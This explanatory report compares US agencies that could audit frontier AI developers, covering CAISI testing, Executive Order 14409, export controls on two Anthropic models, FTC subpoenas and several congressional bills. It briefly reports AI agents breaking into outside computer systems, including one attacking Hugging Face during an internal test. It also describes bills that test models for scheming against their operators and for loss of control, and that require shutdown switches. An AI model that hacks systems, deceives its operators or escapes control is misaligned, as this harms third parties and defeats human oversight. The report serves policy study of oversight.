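# Which US federal agency could be given power to audit AI systems, and what existing audit regimes show

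## What an audit power is, and what federal agencies can do now

A federal audit power over artificial intelligence would be a US agency's legal right to examine the companies that build the most capable AI systems, or to oversee private auditors who do. As of December 2026, no federal law gives any agency a general power of this kind. Agencies test some models with the developers' agreement and can apply older export and consumer protection laws to AI companies, but none can routinely demand to see how a developer manages the risk of a catastrophe.

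The question of which agency could audit AI systems concerns the handful of companies that train frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies are called frontier developers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several bills in Congress define it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer's safety framework is its written rules for finding and reducing catastrophic risk (mass casualties or very large damage from a model). Much of the debate over audits is about who, other than the developer, should check that the rules are good enough and that the company follows them.

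Political interest grew in 2026 after AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into outside computer systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called these break-ins the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. The candidates for an audit power are the Departments of Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services, the security agencies, and a new body that Congress would have to create.

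### Audits, evaluations, inspections and licences

An examination power is a government body's legal right to demand access to a company's premises, records, staff or systems without the company's agreement. The most familiar example is in banking, where government examiners visit each US bank at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. They read loan files, question managers, compare what they find with the rules, and report to the bank's board. The bank cannot turn them away, because a statute gives them the right to be there.

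In an audit, someone outside a company examines its systems, records and conduct against a stated standard and reports the findings. A private accounting firm that checks a bank's annual accounts is carrying out an audit, but its access comes from a contract. An audit therefore doesn't require a legal power to examine, and most of what the US government does with AI developers today also depends on agreement.

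An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, for instance by counting its successes on a set of hacking tasks. An audit may include evaluations, but it also covers records, security and management. A test showing that a model can break into a network doesn't show whether the company protects the model from thieves, or whether managers ignored a warning from their own staff before release.

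Inspection is an on-the-spot check of a site, a machine or a set of files, and is one of the tools an examiner uses. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it acts. An agency can do either without the other. In June 2026, the Commerce Department came close to demanding a licence from Anthropic, a company it had never inspected.

### The six parts of an audit power

Proposals that all use the word "audit" can differ a great deal in substance. Six parts make it possible to compare them:

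- The right of access settles what the auditor may see and whether the company can refuse. Access to a finished model is much less than access to internal messages, security logs and staff.
- The standard is what the auditor measures the company against. It might be a government rule, a test score or the developer's own safety framework. An audit against the developer's framework can catch a broken promise, but it will pass a weak promise that the company kept.
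- Someone has to do the work. Agency staff can do it, or private auditors whom the company pays. Several proposals would have the government license such auditors, under the name independent verification organizations (IVOs).
- Frequency matters because models change quickly. An audit can come every year, before each release, or only after something has gone wrong.
- The report needs readers. It may go to the company alone, to the agency, to Congress or to the public.
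- A bad finding needs a consequence, which can run from a private letter to a fine or an order that stops a release.

A state bill shows how a legislature might fill in several of these. In May 2026 the Illinois General Assembly passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which would take effect on January 1, 2027. *AI: The Washington Report* (Hecht, Barron and Teo, 2026) describes the act as requiring independent outside auditors to examine the safety practices of the largest frontier developers every year. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, with civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation. The audit requirement was the first of its kind to pass any state legislature, and federal law has no equivalent.

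### What agencies can already do to a developer

Five federal arrangements come closest to an audit power. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, examines models by agreement. Executive Order 14409 set up a second voluntary channel, focused on models' hacking ability. Commerce once used export-control law to restrict who could use two of Anthropic's models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed two developers. A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has been responsible for coordinating federal policy since October 2026.

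| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | Export-control letter | FTC subpoenas | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By consent, to models | By consent, to models, for up to 30 days | None | Compulsory, to documents and testimony | None announced |
| Standard | No binding one | Classified test of cyber capability | National security, with no published test | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | None announced |
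| Who does the work | CAISI staff | Security agencies; the NSA director decides which models count | Commerce officials | FTC staff | Four officials, as coordinators |
| How often | Around major releases | When a developer offers a model | When Commerce chooses | When the FTC opens an inquiry | No schedule |
| Who sees the report | No duty to publish | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | No audit report | FTC staff, unless a public case follows | No report |
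| Consequence | None | None that binds the developer | Immediate licence requirement | Lawsuit or settlement | None announced |

### CAISI and testing by agreement

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023, just after Executive Order 14110 on safe AI. The administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department body that writes technical standards and has no general regulatory power. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute remained. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 its initials had become CAISSI, after a White House order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

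Its access to models comes from agreements with developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, let NIST work with each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identified two weaknesses: the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out some frontier developers. Commerce reduced the second weakness in May 2026 with new agreements covering Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Neither round of agreements included Meta.

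CAISI therefore has part of the access an auditor needs and a technical staff to use it. It has no binding standard to hold a company to, and a developer that dislikes the results can release its model anyway. The center also lacks a statute of its own, so a Commerce secretary can rename it or change its task, as Lutnick did in 2025. A bipartisan discussion draft in the House, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would write the center into law. Its tests have still produced real findings, which a later section discusses.

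### Executive Order 14409 and the classified test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Its third section deals with frontier models in two steps.

The first is a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, decides which models cross it after consulting other officials. The definition doesn't use the 10^26 operations in the bills, so a model that hacks well could be covered even if it took less computing power than one that falls outside the definition.

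The second step is a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no minimum period of access, so a developer could offer a few days and still comply.

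The standard covers only cyber capability, not biological weapons, loss of control over a model or the quality of a company's management. The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, or for one that releases a model after a worrying test. It also provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. An executive order alone could hardly have gone much further, because a president can direct agencies but needs a statute to require a private company to open its files.

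The choice of agencies offers a clue to who might one day hold an audit power. Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role, although CAISI already had the testing agreements. The Congressional Research Service read the order as part of a wider move from AI safety, such as whether a model's behavior fits human values, to AI security, such as defense against cyberattacks. It also said the voluntary design could fail if major developers decline to join, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. Developers who do join also face risks, because they may have to answer probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and sensitive details gathered in federal systems could attract attackers.

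Secrecy has made the framework hard to judge. The White House met its August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start to use the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, federal agencies had been sued, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported both the lawsuit and criticism of the framework from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a published list of hacking tasks would help both attackers and developers who want to train for the test. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on who gets tested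 and what happens next.

Another objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch its errors. Mingyan Liu made this argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, and proposed that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centers take no money from the developers they would assess and already have secure facilities. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order leaves undefined.

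The proposal would add a second reviewer and cause a modest delay. It would do less to make the review independent of the government, because the centers Liu names work under Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department.

### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department separately imposed one on Anthropic. It directed the company to obtain US approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This did not formally contradict the order, because the disclaimer covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorizes, and the order does not change agencies' powers under other laws.

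The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules cover technology as well as goods, and they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Agencies must normally publish a draft of a new rule and take comments, but Lawfare explained that the bureau can avoid that delay by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security noted that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

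Applying one to the use of an AI model was new. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export-control law because it reached people who only used the models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found two substantive legal grounds in the letter, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog showed that both fit the restrictions poorly. One was a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter restricted all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other was a clause of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Anthropic also had a plausible defense in an exception for software already in wide circulation.

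The controls lasted less than three weeks. In June the government cleared Mythos 5 for some US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. By July 1 it had lifted the controls on both models, according to an Anthropic statement reported by MLex (2026). Anthropic said the directive followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Of the six parts, the letter had a consequence, the strongest the government has imposed on a frontier developer, but almost none of the others. It gave officials no right to inspect Anthropic. It was not based on a published standard, so other developers could not tell from it what would bring the same treatment. According to Anthropic, the evidence came from another company's researchers. An agency with a working audit power could have checked for itself how serious the flaw was before it acted, and confirmed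 the repair afterwards.

The episode probably made the voluntary channels less voluntary. Mayer Brown described another developer that, at the government's request, released new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, though no statute required it to. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the order's framework. A developer that has watched Commerce restrict a competitor's models overnight has reason to agree to such requests, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects industry compliance. Such pressure can get the government early access to a model, but it doesn't give developers settled rules or produce a public report.

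### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

Of the five arrangements, only the FTC's gives officials compulsory access to a developer's records and staff. In mid-October 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

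The FTC can demand documents and sworn testimony, which CAISI's agreements do not guarantee. If a company refuses, the Commission can ask a federal court to order it to comply. But the legal standard the Commission enforces limits its reach. The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices, and a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it may have deceived its customers. A violation would be harder to show if the framework was vague, or if the model endangers people who never bought anything.

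An FTC inquiry also starts from a suspicion and ends when the case does, but the Commission can sometimes secure recurring reviews through a settlement. Its 2019 order against Facebook requires an independent assessor to review the company's privacy program every two years for 20 years. The FTC could require recurring outside audits of an AI company in the same way without a new law, but only if the company has first been the target of a case, and only on the subject of that case.

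### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, while the FTC's inquiry was under way, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that Trump called "morally binding". The signers endorsed "four layers of controls and auditing", which would involve evaluators from outside each company and independent oversight at board level. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

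The Accord uses auditing terms but gives the government no role in the work. Basu summarizes the arrangement as companies policing themselves, and the text refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic signed the Accord, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

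Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, to build on the Accord. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists its four leaders: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Defense Department Under Secretary for Research and Engineering Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff. They are to coordinate federal efforts and deal with outside groups. These groups range from AI companies to consumers and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

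Trump did not say what powers the Force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). A presidential announcement cannot give a task force the right to enter a company or fine it, so any legal authority the Force has must come through its members' agencies. The obvious one is Ferguson's FTC, which already has subpoenas out. None of the leaders is from the Commerce Department, although Commerce has both the testing agreements and the export controls.

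The most visible official change that autumn was in terminology. The renaming order calls on Congress to adopt "super intelligence" in law, but for now it keeps the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. NIST retitled its AI page to match, but the page still describes the institute's work as research, testing, guidelines and standards, and does not mention enforcement. The FTC used authority it already had when it demanded testimony in late October. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law letting any of these agencies examine a frontier developer on a regular schedule.

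## Proposals for the Energy Department, Health and Human Services, the security agencies or a new agency

Members of Congress have been proposing a federal auditor for AI since 2023, but they have disagreed about where to put it. The early plans generally called for a new body. In 2025 the main Senate bill placed the auditor in the Department of Energy, and in 2026, after AI agents began breaking into outside systems, members of both parties turned to the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security. Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Most of them base the audit power on the chosen agency's existing expertise, so the choice of agency would largely determine what the auditor looks for.

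### The Senate frameworks of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create a new agency to license AI development above a certain scale. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law that would require companies to register with "an independent oversight body" if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit licence applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers.

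Tying the audit to a licence largely solves the problem of access, because a company that shut the auditors out could not get its licence. It also makes the regulator's job very large, since far more companies sell facial recognition than train frontier models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the framework, arguing that nobody can foresee which abilities a new model will have, so developers should not be free to skip risk management. But its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* asked for a bill with specific criteria for which systems need a licence, which the oversight body would adjust as it learned more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly said that licensing would first require clear definitions. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new organization to check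 how companies use AI and to license the software.

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower plan in an April 2024 letter to Senate leaders, published by Senator Reed's office (2024). It addressed four "extreme risks": biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. It covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and were either general-purpose or intended for use in one of those four fields. A developer would notify the overseer before starting to train such a model, protect it from theft, and get a licence before releasing it. The overseer could license a low-risk model for open-source release and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report large purchases and verify their customers' identities.

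The senators did not settle on an overseer. They listed four possible homes and gave a reason for each:

- A new interagency body could copy the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign purchases of American companies. It would use each department's specialists and keep them in touch with one another.
- The Commerce Department could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs export controls.
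- The Energy Department knows high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories, and has long experience with classified information and national security.
- A new agency might suit risks that "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions".

Neither Health and Human Services nor the NSA was on the list, although biological and cyber weapons were two of the four risks. The senators expected to cover those subjects through staffing, since whichever body Congress chose could borrow specialists in biosecurity and in chemical, cyber and nuclear security from other agencies to work with AI scientists and engineers.

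The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the plan but thought it left out a major risk. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that a highly autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even if the people using it meant well, because its developers might be unable to control it. Adding this risk to the mandate would weaken the case for giving the job to any existing agency. The government has employed specialists in the four kinds of weapon for decades, but no department has comparable experience with software that escapes its developer's control.

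The four senators, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, turned their plan into a bill in December 2024 and chose the Commerce Department. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, describes an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within the department.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal also moved away from proposing a new body, at least as a first step. On September 29, 2025, they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The bill's wording is broader and weaker than the description in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, which said the bill would force the most powerful developers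 to submit their models for government testing before the models reach the market.

The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The Energy secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will stay outside the program until Congress acts. The duties start early because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to begin a training run, so the Energy Department could ask questions months before a release.

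A developer must hand over, on request, whatever is "necessary to carry out the program". The bill's examples are the system's code, its training data, the interface or other software that runs it, detailed information about its training and design, and its weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. This is much deeper access than CAISI's agreements guarantee, but every example concerns the model. S. 2938 therefore creates a compulsory evaluation but only part of an audit, because it doesn't mention premises, interviews with staff, internal messages or security logs. Energy's testers might discover that a model deceives its operators and still have no clear right to find out whether the company's managers knew.

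The bill puts pressure on developers mainly by banning deployment. No one may give outsiders access to a covered system, or publish it as open source, without meeting the duties to participate and hand over material. But the bill sets no passing score or deadline for finishing a test, and it gives the secretary no power to withhold approval, so a developer that cooperated fully could lawfully release a model that did badly.

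The ban also does not cover a developer's internal use. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). S. 2938 would have let the Energy Department demand access to the unreleased model if it was above the threshold, but the ban would not have stopped OpenAI from running it.

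A developer that refuses to participate, withholds material or deploys in breach of the ban would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no upper limit. The bill doesn't specify which official would bring the case or how a company could appeal. It also contains no rule on trade secrets, even though the government would hold the weights of competing companies' models.

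The program would test for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", meaning that a system deceives the people who run it. They also include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. A weapons laboratory has no obvious way to test for these. The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to cover any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which ordinary chatbots often do. The testers would use teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. Each participant would get a formal report, but the bill doesn't require a public one.

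Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and then update it every year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. It must also suggest changes in organization or funding, such as a new office or agency. The program must also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, up to "potential nationalization". The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

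S. 2938 therefore postpones the decision about who should hold the power permanently. The delay would let Congress see test results before choosing. But the Energy Department would advise on whether another body should take over its work, and the department has an interest in the answer.

The sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026, a week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly voiced fears about their own products. The senators wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They argued that the summer's break-ins had removed any doubt about the harm swarms of agents could do to computer infrastructure.

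Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. He warned against rules that would "smother American innovation". President Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. Johnson's objection applies to a mandatory regulator in any department, and in autumn 2026 it mattered more than how well suited the Energy Department was to the role.

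Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP America AI Act of 2026 apparently includes the evaluation program in S. 2938. Its Title VI has sections headed "Obligation to participate; enforcement and penalties" and "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", the same headings as the two operative parts of S. 2938. The seventeen-title bill also covers chatbots, copyright, children's safety and the electricity costs of data centers. Mills (2026) wrote in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the bill proposed mandatory third-party audits. Its only section on auditing AI is headed "Audits for bias and training on ethics", under the title "Bias mitigation and equity". A bias audit tests whether a system treats groups of people differently, so a developer could pass one while taking poor care of a model that can help build weapons.

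### The case for and against the Energy Department

Those who favor the Energy Department for the role point to its national laboratories. According to the findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill, the 17 laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, with decades of experience in advanced computing. The department also has secure buildings and staff with security clearances, which a tester needs to hold model weights safely.

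Other agencies would find it very hard to match the Energy Department's claim to test AI systems for nuclear weapons risks. Testing whether a model can give away secret weapons data requires recognizing a correct answer, which only people with access to the secrets can do. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, designed the ATOMIC Act of July 2026 around this expertise. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the bill would have the laboratories test advanced systems for nuclear-related risks under a seven-year program that would report to Congress annually.

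KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) lists what the bill treats as a nuclear incident: help with making or acquiring a nuclear weapon, the output of restricted data, a loss of control over nuclear weapons or facilities, interference by terrorists or foreign adversaries, and scheming that involves any of these. According to the sponsors' announcement, the duties apply only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, but KSL reported that they would also apply to developers that use a very large amount of training compute. Unlike S. 2938, the bill protects trade secrets. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told KSL that the bill would gather evidence and would not put guardrails on AI, which lawmakers could discuss later.

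The argument for Energy is weaker outside nuclear matters, and current law complicates it. According to its official title, the ATOMIC Act (*AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, 2026) directs the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to set up the program. The NNSA is the part of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons and oversees the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. But under the U.S. Code section *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, the NNSA may spend its AI money only on its nuclear security missions.

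The ATOMIC Act fits inside that limit. A general program like the one in S. 2938, which also covers hacking and loss of control, would fit less well. The law that sets the limit leaves other parts of Energy free to run a national security AI program. According to the legislation database AGORA's summary of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, the NNSA can also support outside programs if they pay the full cost and its nuclear work does not suffer. Unless Congress writes an exception, the general program would have to operate apart from the weapons laboratories or pay them for their help. The laboratories' secure facilities and cleared staff are much of the reason for choosing Energy.

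The Energy Department also builds AI. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) summarizes the 2024 bill, now defunct, as a $2.4-billion-a-year program in which the department would both develop advanced AI and evaluate its risks. A department that depends on AI companies as partners may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass them. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. S. 2938 doesn't separate its evaluators from the department's own AI work.

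### The NSA and the Department of Homeland Security

Three bills from the summer of 2026 would give compulsory powers to security agencies. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* and the American AI Security Act, which was introduced on September 18 and later described by Mills, both rely on the NSA. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) from Representative Lieu's office, relies on the Department of Homeland Security.

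| | Secure AI Development Act | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Warner (Democrat) | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) |
| Agency | NSA, with NIST keeping a register of models | NSA | Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency CISA writing detailed rules |
| When it acts | At least 21 days before release | Before release | In an emergency |
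| Developer's duty | Provide the model, including its weights | Provide full access for evaluation | Build a way to shut the model down, report incidents, obey orders |
| Risks covered | Serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Loss of control and other emergencies |

Warner's bill divides the work among several offices. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would develop the tests that determine which abilities make a model dangerous enough to be covered. NIST, the Commerce secretary, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose members, and outside experts would join them. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would receive the models, NIST would report violations, and the attorney general would enforce the law. This arrangement partly answers Mingyan Liu's objection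 to the NSA's double role under Executive Order 14409. It would also put employees of AI companies on the board that writes the tests, although they could not vote on matters from which they or their employers would directly and materially benefit.

The bill's penalty is lenient. The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938, and the attorney general must first give the company seven days to withdraw the model and let the NSA examine it. A company could release a model without notice, take it down within a week of a warning, and pay nothing. If it had published the weights, withdrawing the model would achieve little, because other people would already have copies. The NSA's findings would lead only to "voluntary security guidance", so the agency could not use them to stop a release.

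One provision would also let companies that run power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure test a new model against their own systems in a secure NSA facility before its release. They would learn which weaknesses to fix before attackers could use the model.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's bill conflicts more directly with the voluntary approach of Executive Order 14409, and Mills presented the American AI Security Act as a response to it. *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Senator Kelly's office, describes an earlier bill that would give the NSA an advisory role, writing guidance to help protect American AI from foreign adversaries. Developers may speak more openly about their weaknesses to an adviser than to an examiner, and it is unclear whether the NSA could be both.

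The main objection to giving a security agency this power is secrecy. By October 2026 critics were calling the administration's unpublished testing framework a de facto licensing system, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A law requiring NSA review would give such an arrangement more force but would not necessarily make it more open.

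Developers also have reason to worry that the NSA could use their models for its own operations. The agency breaks into foreign computer systems, and a model that finds unknown flaws in software would help it do so. The clause in Warner's bill that requires access to the weights does not limit what else the agency may do with them.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their most powerful AI systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Homeland Security could order a shutdown, slowdown or suspension after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Roll Call reported that a company without a working switch would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. Brendan Steinhauser, who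 heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill because no law guarantees that companies can stop a system that has escaped human control.

Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a developer can withdraw a commercial model quickly. It suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user because it had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time, as the export controls required. An agent already working inside another company's network is much harder to stop. An auditor would need to test a shutdown switch in advance to know whether it worked in that case. Homeland Security would also depend on incident reports from the companies it might shut down. The bill adds the consequence missing from S. 2938, which would provide some of the information Homeland Security needs before ordering a shutdown.

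The White House has meanwhile opted for private auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Any penalty for missing the deadline would have to come from the agencies of the Force's members.

### Health and Human Services

None of the main bills on frontier AI would give the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) general power over frontier models. Proposals for HHS have focused on biology. In July 2023 Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which would have required the HHS emergency preparedness office to assess whether AI, including open-source models, could help someone develop new pathogens or biological or chemical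 weapons. The bill would not have given the office any right to examine developers, and Congress did not pass it.

HHS comes up more often because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is part of it. At the May 2023 hearing where Altman proposed licensing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deployed AI widely. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt had made a fuller proposal for a regulator that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. Both men wanted a new agency that would follow the FDA's method of placing the burden of proof on companies before they sell a product. Neither suggested that the FDA's drug reviewers should take on AI.

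The FDA's method for approving drugs does not transfer easily to general-purpose AI models. A drug company asks for approval to treat a stated disease, and the FDA weighs the benefit to patients with that disease against the side effects. A general-purpose model has no single use to evaluate, and its risks depend on what millions of users ask it to do.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give health agencies a more modest role. It proposes a common hazard scale for models, which NIST, Energy's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write together within six months. The scale would follow the example of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, another part of HHS, sets for laboratories that handle pathogens. Health officials would help decide how dangerous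 a model's biological knowledge is and which safeguards the model needs. This role suits their expertise and doesn't require them to judge a company's defenses against hackers.

### The argument over a new agency

Supporters of a new agency say that frontier models raise cyber, biological and control problems together, while each existing department is strong in only one or two of these areas. A new agency would also have no industry to promote and no older mission competing for its director's attention. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning the Commerce Department's testing center into such an agency. Congress would make the center permanent by statute, rename it the US AI Security Institute, move it out of the department, and authorize it to set and enforce safety standards for the most powerful models. The new agency would therefore start with some staff.

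*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* describes how the staff of such a body might work. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model was still under development. The idea comes from the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and from the Pentagon's practice of stationing inspectors in weapons factories. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. This proposal comes closest of those here to a full examination power, because it covers the company as well as the model. But it doesn't specify which agency would employ the examiners.

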